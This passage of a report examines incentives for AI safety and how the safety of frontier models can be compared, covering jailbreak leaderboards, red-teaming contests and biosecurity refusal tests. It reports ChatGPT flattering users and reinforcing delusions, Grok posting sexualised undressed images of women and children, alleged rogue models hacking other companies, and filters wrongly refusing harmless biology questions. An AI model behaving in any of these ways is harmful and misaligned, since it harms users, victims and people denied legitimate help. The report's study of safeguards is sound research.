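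Consumers' complaints helped to end the flattery, though their own ratings had helped to cause it. The complaints worked quickly because anybody could see the flattery and post a screenshot of it, and because OpenAI could easily return to the previous version. Most safety failures are less visible and harder to fix.

Many users also wanted a warm and agreeable model. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that many people grieved when OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026. One user wrote that people would look back on the decision as a criminal offence. These users were mourning the ordinary model, not the withdrawn update, but such reactions give a company a commercial reason to be careful about making its chatbot less agreeable.

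Usage data can't isolate the effect of the April update. Apptopia estimates in *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) that ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, and attributes the fall to capable new competitors. It also says the market grew by 152%. If that refers to daily users, ChatGPT's daily audience grew by about 65% over the year.

Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, provides a better test because most of the victims were not its customers. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to remove the clothing from photographs of women and children, and Grok posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

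Grok's daily downloads rose from around 500,000 in late December to nearly 1 million in early January, according to Apptopia data reported by Kantrowitz. Its share of daily US users rose from 12.0% to 15.2%. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports a rise from 14% to 17.8%, but its shares cover only three chatbots and add up to 100%, so they are probably the same data with smaller competitors left out.

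Grok's share had already been rising by about one percentage point a month in 2025, before the scandal, but it gained 3.2 points in January alone. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Reuters that the biggest reason was probably promotion on X, which displays Grok in its navigation bar and includes it in some paid subscriptions. Publicity from the scandal may also have drawn curious users. The figures rule out a large, immediate boycott, but they don't establish that people came for the abusive images.

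The surge did not last. Social Media Today cites data from another firm, AppMagic, showing that downloads fell by nearly 60%, from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April. The April figure is about 277,000 a day, fewer than Apptopia's estimate for late December, although the two firms may count differently. X had limited some of Grok's functions to paying users in response to the scandal. The drop could reflect those limits, fading novelty or a damaged reputation. If the limits caused it, the company lost users because of a safeguard. Apptopia found that Grok's worldwide daily use over the first quarter as a whole was 56% higher than in the previous quarter, and that the rate at which US users stopped using it had fallen to 36%, from 45% in the second quarter of 2025.

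Over-refusal also loses sales. Customers notice it at once but rarely learn of a crime that a filter prevented, which probably explains why Anthropic worked so quickly to reduce Fable's mistaken interventions after users complained. Commercial pressure can therefore improve safeguards by rewarding more precise filters. But a company can also stop the complaints by removing the filter, and some restrictions turn away paying customers even when they work perfectly. Early in 2026, OpenAI was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT despite opposition inside the company. Kantrowitz expects such products to become harder to hold back once AI companies have to report quarterly results to shareholders.

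### A customer that wanted fewer guardrails

Governments could use their purchasing power to demand safer AI. Tomei and colleagues give the example of the US military, whose $916 billion budget lets it impose strict security and performance rules on suppliers. They also cite NASA's Apollo programme, whose demands for reliability advanced computing and materials that civilian industries later used. In both examples, the buyer wanted equipment that worked and kept the buyer's secrets. Within a year of their paper, the US Defense Department was using its purchasing power to get restrictions removed.

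Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), citing a later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and on February 26 it refused.

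The next day, OpenAI announced a deal that would in effect replace Claude with ChatGPT in classified settings, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries, according to Fortune (2026). Defence contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department.

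Anthropic sued in March, and its executives described the damage in court filings, which The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises:

| Claimed effect | Amount |
|---|---|
| Immediate loss of yearly revenue from current and expected Defense Department contracts | more than $150 million |
| Yearly public-sector revenue that could shrink or disappear if defence contractors cut ties | more than $500 million |
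| Expected revenue lost when a partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project | more than $100 million |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | about $180 million |
| A contract that one customer paused | $15 million |
| A financial technology customer's reduced contract | from $10 million to $5 million |
| Possible reduction in total revenue for 2026 | "multiple billions of dollars" |

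The items overlap, so they can't be added up. Anthropic also had an incentive to present its losses as large because it was asking a court for relief. Still, the first row is the closest to the loss an ordinary dissatisfied customer could cause, and it was about 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time. Most of the larger sums depend on the government's power to frighten other customers. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express what its chief commercial officer called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it.

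Consumers reacted very differently. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports estimates from the data firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday, February 28, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's app at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday, and its revenue from in-app purchases, including subscriptions, rose by 28% and 25% respectively. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

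The lasting effect on ChatGPT was probably small. Its daily US users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but some of that may have been a normal weekend dip, and by Sunday they were only 2% below the previous week's number. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had also been climbing the download rankings before the confrontation. It rose from 124th on January 28 to first a month later, and made most of that climb by February 22.

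So guardrails that protected third parties won Anthropic some paying consumers. These consumers were responding to a public fight between a company and the government, which was simple to follow and easy to take sides in. A stronger bioweapons filter will rarely get that kind of attention. Anthropic's total revenue kept growing during the dispute, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the designation, or how many business customers chose the company because it refused.

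The courts have disagreed about the punishment. Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026) reported in August that a federal judge in California had found one designation unlawful retaliation. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This is the familiar complaint about over-refusal, but this customer's operations are ones where a refusal could lead to deaths. Anthropic replied that AI wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case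 Next?* (2026) argued in November that the court probably will.

Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Another developer that saw what happened to Anthropic might reasonably decide to leave such limits out of its contracts.

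### What insurers will cover

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Tomei and colleagues give the example of commercial building owners, who replaced roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Cyber insurers similarly charge less to companies with good security and refuse to cover some others. For AI, an insurer might require a business to test its chatbot or keep a person in charge of large payments.

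Some insurers have limited their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose policy contains such an exclusion has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself. That gives the business more reason to be careful, if it has the money to pay, but it also leaves the insurer with little reason to check whether the chatbot is safe.

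Other insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for losses when a model performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could qualify. This kind of insurance rewards reliability, because the insurer can measure it and the customer bears the loss. Harm from a model that helps a scammer while working as expected would be much harder to cover.

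Tomei and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles to a larger market for AI insurance. Insurers can't easily inspect how a model reaches its answers, and they don't know how courts will divide the blame for an accident. Many businesses also build on the same few models. An insurer can cover a thousand restaurants against fire because few of them are likely to burn down at the same time, but one flaw in a popular model could produce a thousand claims at once.

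Catastrophes are the hardest to insure. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A small policy would do little to improve safety. In the earlier example, a firm that stood to lose only $10 billion from a $1,000 billion accident spent nothing on prevention. An insurer whose exposure stopped at $10 billion would have just as little reason to demand prevention.

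Tomei and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds for AI, which could add some insurance capacity. Investors receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The contract has to define the disaster in advance, which is fairly easy for an earthquake of a given magnitude but much harder for an AI accident of a kind nobody has seen. If the definition doesn't cover what happens, the bond may not pay out even if victims' losses are large.

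### What investors and auditors look for

Tomei and colleagues value an AI investment as E(X) − λσ(X). E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely profits might vary, and λ is the investor's dislike of that variation. The formula explains why an investor would pay for some kinds of safety and not for others. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a developer can spend $1 billion on safety in one of two ways:

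| Developer's choice | Expected profit ($bn) | Standard deviation ($bn) | Value to investor ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing extra | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Prevent failures that drive customers away | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Prevent harm to strangers | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The investor most prefers the developer that protects its own business and least prefers the one that protects strangers. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected profit leaves out harm to others unless somebody includes it. A court could do so by awarding damages. If careless developers had to pay strangers an average of $2 billion, the value of the first option would fall to $6 billion or less, and the investor would prefer to prevent the harm.

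Tomei and colleagues use BP's 2010 oil spill as their example of investor pressure. The spill cost the company $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements and cut its market value by $105 billion. Investors had not prevented the accident, but they had a strong reason to demand better safety afterwards, largely because BP had to pay for the damage. Tomei and colleagues also cite BP's later investment in renewable energy as a result of such pressure, but in February 2025 BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year, while investors were pressing for higher returns.

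AI investors receive unusually frank warnings. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and according to Nolan, about 94 of the document's roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business. Investors still bought the company's shares in record amounts. They may have believed the warning and bought anyway, because a catastrophe that ended the economy would destroy the value of every other share too. An investor can't escape that loss by choosing a safer company, and so has little financial reason to pay more for shares in one that makes the catastrophe slightly less likely.

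Morningstar advised investors to look for disclosures about safety incidents, testing and monitoring, and to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its best models. An investor who follows this advice will welcome a safeguard that prevents an expensive scandal but may object to one that only delays a launch.

Audits can help insurers, buyers and investors act on their priorities, but don't change those priorities. Tomei and colleagues describe how Zoom hired outside security firms after weaknesses in its video calls became public during the pandemic, and then strengthened its encryption. Zoom's users were worried about their own conversations, so the company had customers to win back. An audit of a bioweapons filter could be just as thorough but attract no new customers. It would matter more to an insurer or a court that could make the developer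 pay for a failure.

### Lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The suits concern some of the same behaviour as the GPT-4o episode. The attorneys general allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to hurt themselves or others. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI already faced dozens of private suits, plus one each from Florida and British Columbia.

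The states also accuse OpenAI of endangering people who never used ChatGPT. According to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they describe rogue models that hacked into other companies, and say this harm was foreseeable. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. That demand is unusual because it aims to prevent a catastrophe rather than compensate people after one. A judge would also have to decide what counts as showing alignment, which researchers haven't agreed on.

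OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and would keep improving them. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The Associated Press notes that all the allegations may predate that version. But the states doubt it is any safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the teen version's protections didn't work as intended. OpenAI also said it had found nothing close to July's Hugging Face break-in while reviewing its misaligned models.

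These allegations are untested, but such lawsuits can be expensive. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young users of Facebook and Instagram, and promised stronger safety measures. A sum that large can make it worthwhile to protect teenagers even if they then spend less time on a product. OpenAI launched its teen version two months after Florida sued. The lawsuit may have prompted the launch, but bad publicity and the private suits could also explain the timing.

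The states are suing under consumer protection laws, and a central claim is that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT. This approach works best against a company that has made reassuring statements to its customers. A developer that promised little about safety could be harder to sue for deception, even if its models were more dangerous. The states' claims about rogue agents will test how far courts will extend these laws to protect people who aren't customers.

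People can also sue only if they know that AI harmed them. The parents of a teenager can read the conversations on their child's phone, and a hacked company can trace the intrusion. But a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam email will probably never learn which model wrote it. After a large enough catastrophe, victims could win in court and still not be fully compensated, because they could collect only what the developer owns.

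Meta urged its competitors to adopt similar safety measures soon after it settled. OpenAI has made a similar appeal, saying it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Both companies have an interest in rules that also bind their rivals.

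## Can anyone compare the safety of two AI models today?

A hospital that wanted the safer of two AI models would probably start with their system cards. If it wanted to know which model is less likely to help somebody make a biological weapon, it would find that developers disagree about how much help is too much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta define their thresholds so differently that a model could cross Anthropic's but stay below Meta's only because a rival already offered the same help.

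Developers also choose different tests. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists eight companies' tests side by side. It notes that Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks written with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, but did not test for chemical risk. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed of that spring. Developers decide which details to include, so the researchers checked each report against STREAM, a separate standard for what a developer should disclose about such tests.

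Descriptions of safeguards were even more uneven. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had outlined their filters and published decent evidence that the filters worked. Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its filters. xAI, the developer of Grok, said it had deployed filters but did not say what they did or how well they worked.

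Developers rarely publish numbers in matching units. Anthropic counted serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts to get past its weapons filters, while OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests. The hospital can't convert one figure into the other because the topics, attackers and definitions of failure all differ. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers usually compare a model with its own predecessor, as OpenAI did with Astra, rather than with competitors' models.

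### What a comparable report would contain

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (GovAI, June 2026) concludes that there is still no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

Two of its seven recommendations would help the hospital directly. One would have developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless questions. The other would have them report in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how capable the model is afterwards. That remaining capability matters because some attacks make a model much less accurate, and therefore less dangerous.

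GovAI also wants separate results for each way a developer sells a model. Anthropic, for example, sells one model as both Fable and Mythos, so a single score would be wrong for at least one of them. GovAI's other recommendations are that developers strengthen safeguards as a model's biological abilities grow, reassess them when somebody finds a weakness, and give vetted researchers wider access under extra oversight.

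These steps would still leave a gap, because most current tests examine only the safeguards around the model itself. A developer gets no credit in such a test for checking customers' identities or banning suspicious accounts, although both measures might stop an attacker. GovAI sketches a framework that would combine all these protections into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker.

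### Many benchmarks, few shared results

The safety of AI models is hard to compare even though many tests exist. In *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project launched in November 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues cited a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on leading models by March 2024. Kaiyom and colleagues also checked whether 24 prominent models had results on five well-known benchmarks. They found full, current results for only 17 of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, and none for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

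HELM Safety ran the same five benchmarks on all 24 models. Its six categories are violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception, with none for biological weapons. It also tests whether models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeated this kind of check on newer models and found similar results. It looked for results on nine benchmarks of safety and responsible AI in the reports on seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the 63 possible results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the nine benchmarks. Nearly all of these developers reported scores on the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding.

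Stanford HAI cautions that developers may still be doing plenty of safety testing, since they run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models. But they rarely report the results on a common set of tests. Some of the empty cells also matter little for guardrails. SimpleQA, for example, measures factual accuracy. Independent websites that rank models don't help much with comparing safety either, because they mostly test reasoning, coding and mathematics.

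HELM Safety has become less useful for choosing among the best models. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1, and Stanford HAI doubts that such small differences mean much.

### Grading the company instead of the model

Two well-known indexes do allow direct comparisons, but mainly between companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and effects on users. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, "current harms", includes benchmark results. The table shows the companies that appear in both:

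| Company | Transparency score, December 2025 (out of 100) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 | Grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 35 | C | C |
| Google | 41 | C | C |
| Meta | 31 | D+ | D- |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 14 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 18 | F | F |

IBM has the highest transparency score, 95, because it tells the public a great deal about its Granite model. This does not mean that Granite is harder to misuse than Claude, since a developer could score well by honestly describing weak safeguards.

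The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the drop may overstate how much more secretive companies became. Stanford CRFM made several indicators harder and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the average would be about 49. Companies did become less cooperative, with only 30% of those the researchers contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before.

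For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts read the evidence on each company, weight each area as they see fit and assign grades, which the institute averages. Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmarks or groups of benchmarks, and most recent models score almost the same on one of them, HELM Safety. The other indicators cover matters such as whistleblower protection, military work and plans for controlling very advanced AI. Companies are also assessed on whether they answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.

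A company can therefore rank higher overall than one whose models behave better. Meta ranks fourth overall, ahead of Alibaba and another Chinese company, Z.ai, but it has a D- for current harms, while they both have a C-. Even the current harms grade covers more than the models' behaviour, including privacy, military use and the handling of past incidents.

These indexes are more useful to the hospital for judging whether a supplier would look for problems and admit to them than for judging which model would refuse a dangerous request. The Future of Life Institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2.

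### AILuminate

AILuminate is an attempt by MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, to build a shared safety test of the models themselves. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) present version 1.0 as the first comprehensive industry-standard benchmark of its kind.

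The testers send a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts in each language, while another 12,000 are public so that developers can practise. A group of AI graders decides which answers break the rules. MLCommons then compares the share of bad answers with that of a reference system and gives one of five grades. The cut-offs on its chart for a related jailbreak test show how wide the grades are:

| Grade | Bad answers compared with the reference system | Share of bad answers in the jailbreak test |
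|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Set by a fixed goal instead | under 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half as many | 0.1–7.7% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many | 7.7–23.1% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times as many | 23.1–46.3% |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many | over 46.3% |

Two systems can both be graded "Good" even though one gives almost three times as many bad answers as the other, a difference most buyers would want to know about. Grades like these also depend on the reference system, so "Good" means roughly as safe as a particular chatbot rather than safe enough for a hospital.

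Stanford HAI reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, all tested with added guardrails, received "very good" grades on AILuminate. But the Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of nine companies and criticised its weak benchmark performance. The two results cover different models, tests and dates, and the AILuminate grades include the effect of guardrails that buyers may have to add themselves.

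The version 1.0 grades describe ordinary use, but somebody seeking a biological weapon is likely to try a jailbreak. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* measures how far each system's grade falls under attack. Of 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade, and six of those fell by two levels. Three systems were "Very Good" in ordinary use, but none did better than "Good" under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that safety scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points.

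This is evidence that a good score in ordinary use doesn't guarantee much resistance to jailbreaks. But it can't help anyone choose a model, because MLCommons replaced the systems' names with numbers. MLCommons also says its graders' error rates aren't yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and the draft covers only single-question conversations in English. MLCommons planned a full version with public rankings for early 2026, but its website still listed the draft in June.

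### The cost of breaking a model

FAR.AI does name the models it tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes its tests of flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They then built 1,500 jailbreaks from known techniques, 1,000 by combining them at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so they tried each jailbreak on a small sample of requests and kept only the promising ones for the full test.

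A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. Three AI graders had to agree that an answer complied with the request, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful information. The results for the newest model from each developer were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
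|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood every attack, which suggests that both companies had effective safety practices over more than one release.

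The counts of successful jailbreaks are probably better figures to compare than the dollar costs. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, some such attacks may still work, but probably fewer than about 0.3% of them. Grok 4.5's rate was 6.3%, at least 20 times as high. The gap in cost is much larger, about 240-fold, and the difference depends on how FAR.AI prices each attempt and calculates the lower limit for models that it didn't break. Timm and colleagues found that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

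The hospital also can't get its answer from the overall ranking. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 did as badly or worse in the other four areas. The announcement that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok "across every domain we tested" is therefore misleading. According to the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works reliably in at least one area.

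Errors by the AI graders make the biology result less certain. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had wrongly reported success in only 2.3% of the cases where the jailbreak had failed, but had missed 23.6% of the real successes, and 33% of those in biology. The graders must have missed more successes for some jailbreaks than for others, because they did find ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. If they had missed a third of the successes for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would have scored only 67% in biology and not counted as universal. The improvement in Grok is probably real, because the same graders assessed both versions. A score of zero is still less reliable in biology than in hacking, where the graders missed 11.4% of the successes.

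All 360 requests are harmful, so the test cannot measure over-refusal. This matters for Claude Fable 5, which launched with very broad biology filters. The filters may have helped it resist the biology attacks, but they could also have made it almost useless to a hospital laboratory. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. These attacks cost more but can work better against strong defences.

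Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks can reliably get the model to give dangerous help. FAR.AI set it at a level developers can reach with publicly described defences that their competitors already use, so falling short is strong evidence of neglect. Meeting it shows only that a model resists a set of common attacks. No recognised body has adopted it as a standard.

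### Testing the newest models

The most up-to-date results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which in early December 2026 had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes the tests, keeps the questions private and runs the tests on new models, often within days of their release. Its biological and chemical benchmarks cover 54 models and measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

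For GPT-6.2 Astra, that chance was 2.9% in biology, and for Google's Gemini 4 Neon it was 6.2%. An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once 25% of the time against Astra and 47% against Neon. After 50 attempts, the figures would be 77% and 96%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth. The calculation still shows why a buyer needs to know how many attempts the test behind a score allowed.

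Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are facing. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never broke any model, so an average rate is a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers could do.

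Biology has its own specialised tests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a set of 542 prompts written by 15 experts with doctorates. Models should refuse 249 of the prompts for everybody, answer 149 only for verified researchers, and answer the remaining 144 for anyone. SecureBio tested 52 models, and their refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Every model with openly published weights refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

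Most models answered nearly all the harmless questions, and the worst answered 75%. Claude Opus 4.7 did far worse on the harmless tier of *RefusalBench*. The tests define harmless biology differently, and SecureBio found that most of the questions models mistakenly refused were close to a dangerous subject. A hospital that studies infectious diseases would ask many such questions, so it could get far more refusals than average.

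SecureBio also found that a model's score can change while its name stays the same. Over about three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter, and it still answered harmless prompts as often as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. BioTIER uses plain requests and doesn't yet test jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well a model resists a determined attacker.

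### Do the rankings agree?

Three of the newest models have scores from both Gray Swan and Scale AI's *Fortress*. Fortress pairs 500 harmful prompts, written by experienced attackers, with 500 harmless ones on similar subjects. For each harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains usable information. Three AI judges answer them, and the risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. Lower is better in every column:

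| Model | Gray Swan, biology | Gray Swan, chemistry | Scale AI, risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% | 13.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% | 16.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% | 14.2 |

Astra ranks first on both tests, but Sol and Neon swap places. Neon is almost twice as easy to break as Sol on Gray Swan's biology test, but has a slightly better risk score from Scale AI. The two results may not really conflict, because Scale AI's test also covers terrorism and financial crime. Its margins of error for Sol and Neon are also 1.5 to 1.9 points, so their order could be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.2's risk score of 15.6 is likewise too close to Neon's and Astra's to rank it above or below either with any confidence.

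Another Fortress result gives buyers reason to be cautious about rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has a risk score of 13.0, lower than any of these newer models, but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts. Fortress can also score developers that use strict filters too favourably, because it counts a blocked harmful prompt as safe but doesn't count a blocked harmless prompt as a refusal. A product whose filter blocked everything would get a perfect zero on both measures.

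Grok's results vary most from test to test. It had the weakest safeguards in FAR.AI's July comparison, and the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F. But in September, xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 came first on a refusal test by the company LatchBio. That test mixes routine biological tasks with 46 dangerous ones disguised as ordinary research. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and was the only model to score above 50% on both.

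These findings are compatible. FAR.AI tested an earlier version of Grok, and even in that version its expert found no universal biology jailbreak. LatchBio tested whether a model notices a hidden danger, rather than whether it resists a jailbreak. Grok came first in LatchBio's test but still failed to refuse about four in ten of the dangerous tasks. xAI had an obvious reason to publicise a test it won, and a buyer who read only that announcement would get a much better impression of Grok than one who read only FAR.AI's findings.

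### Who runs the tests, and what can a buyer conclude?

Each of these testers has ties that a buyer should know about. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. FAR.AI, also a non-profit, has helped various developers improve their safeguards, according to its *Model evaluation* page. It also leads a group that builds weapons-related tests for the EU's AI Office. SecureBio helped write some of Anthropic's virology tests. MLCommons developed its jailbreak benchmark with researchers from universities and industry, in partnership with public bodies in Singapore. HELM Safety and the transparency index come mainly from academics.

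Gray Swan and Scale AI are businesses with closer connections to developers. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models do well on Gray Swan's tests. Gray Swan publishes an independence policy, and OpenAI's latest model also did better than Google's and Anthropic's on Fortress, so favouritism probably doesn't explain OpenAI's good scores on Gray Swan's tests. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, yet Meta's Muse Spark has a risk score of 20.2, much worse than the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These signs are reassuring, but outsiders can't fully check a test whose questions are secret.

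The hospital can use the available results to rule out models with very weak safeguards. In July, the results showed that common attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro far more easily than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Open-weight models also generally have weaker protection. SecureBio found this for biology, and *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also fared worst in Gray Swan's tests of AI agents.

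The hospital can't yet say with much confidence which of the best closed models is safest. The gaps between them are small, the tests measure different things, and none of the tests covers everything a developer does to stop misuse. If the hospital cares about biology, it should look at results for biology and at over-refusal on questions like its own, since overall rankings can hide both.

The hospital should also check that the tested product is the one it would be buying. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13. By September, the filters were interrupting far fewer biology questions, and by November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2. The hospital could ask its supplier to repeat a named test whenever the model or its filters change, using the same filter settings the hospital would use.

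## What does the lack of a common measure do to developers' incentives?

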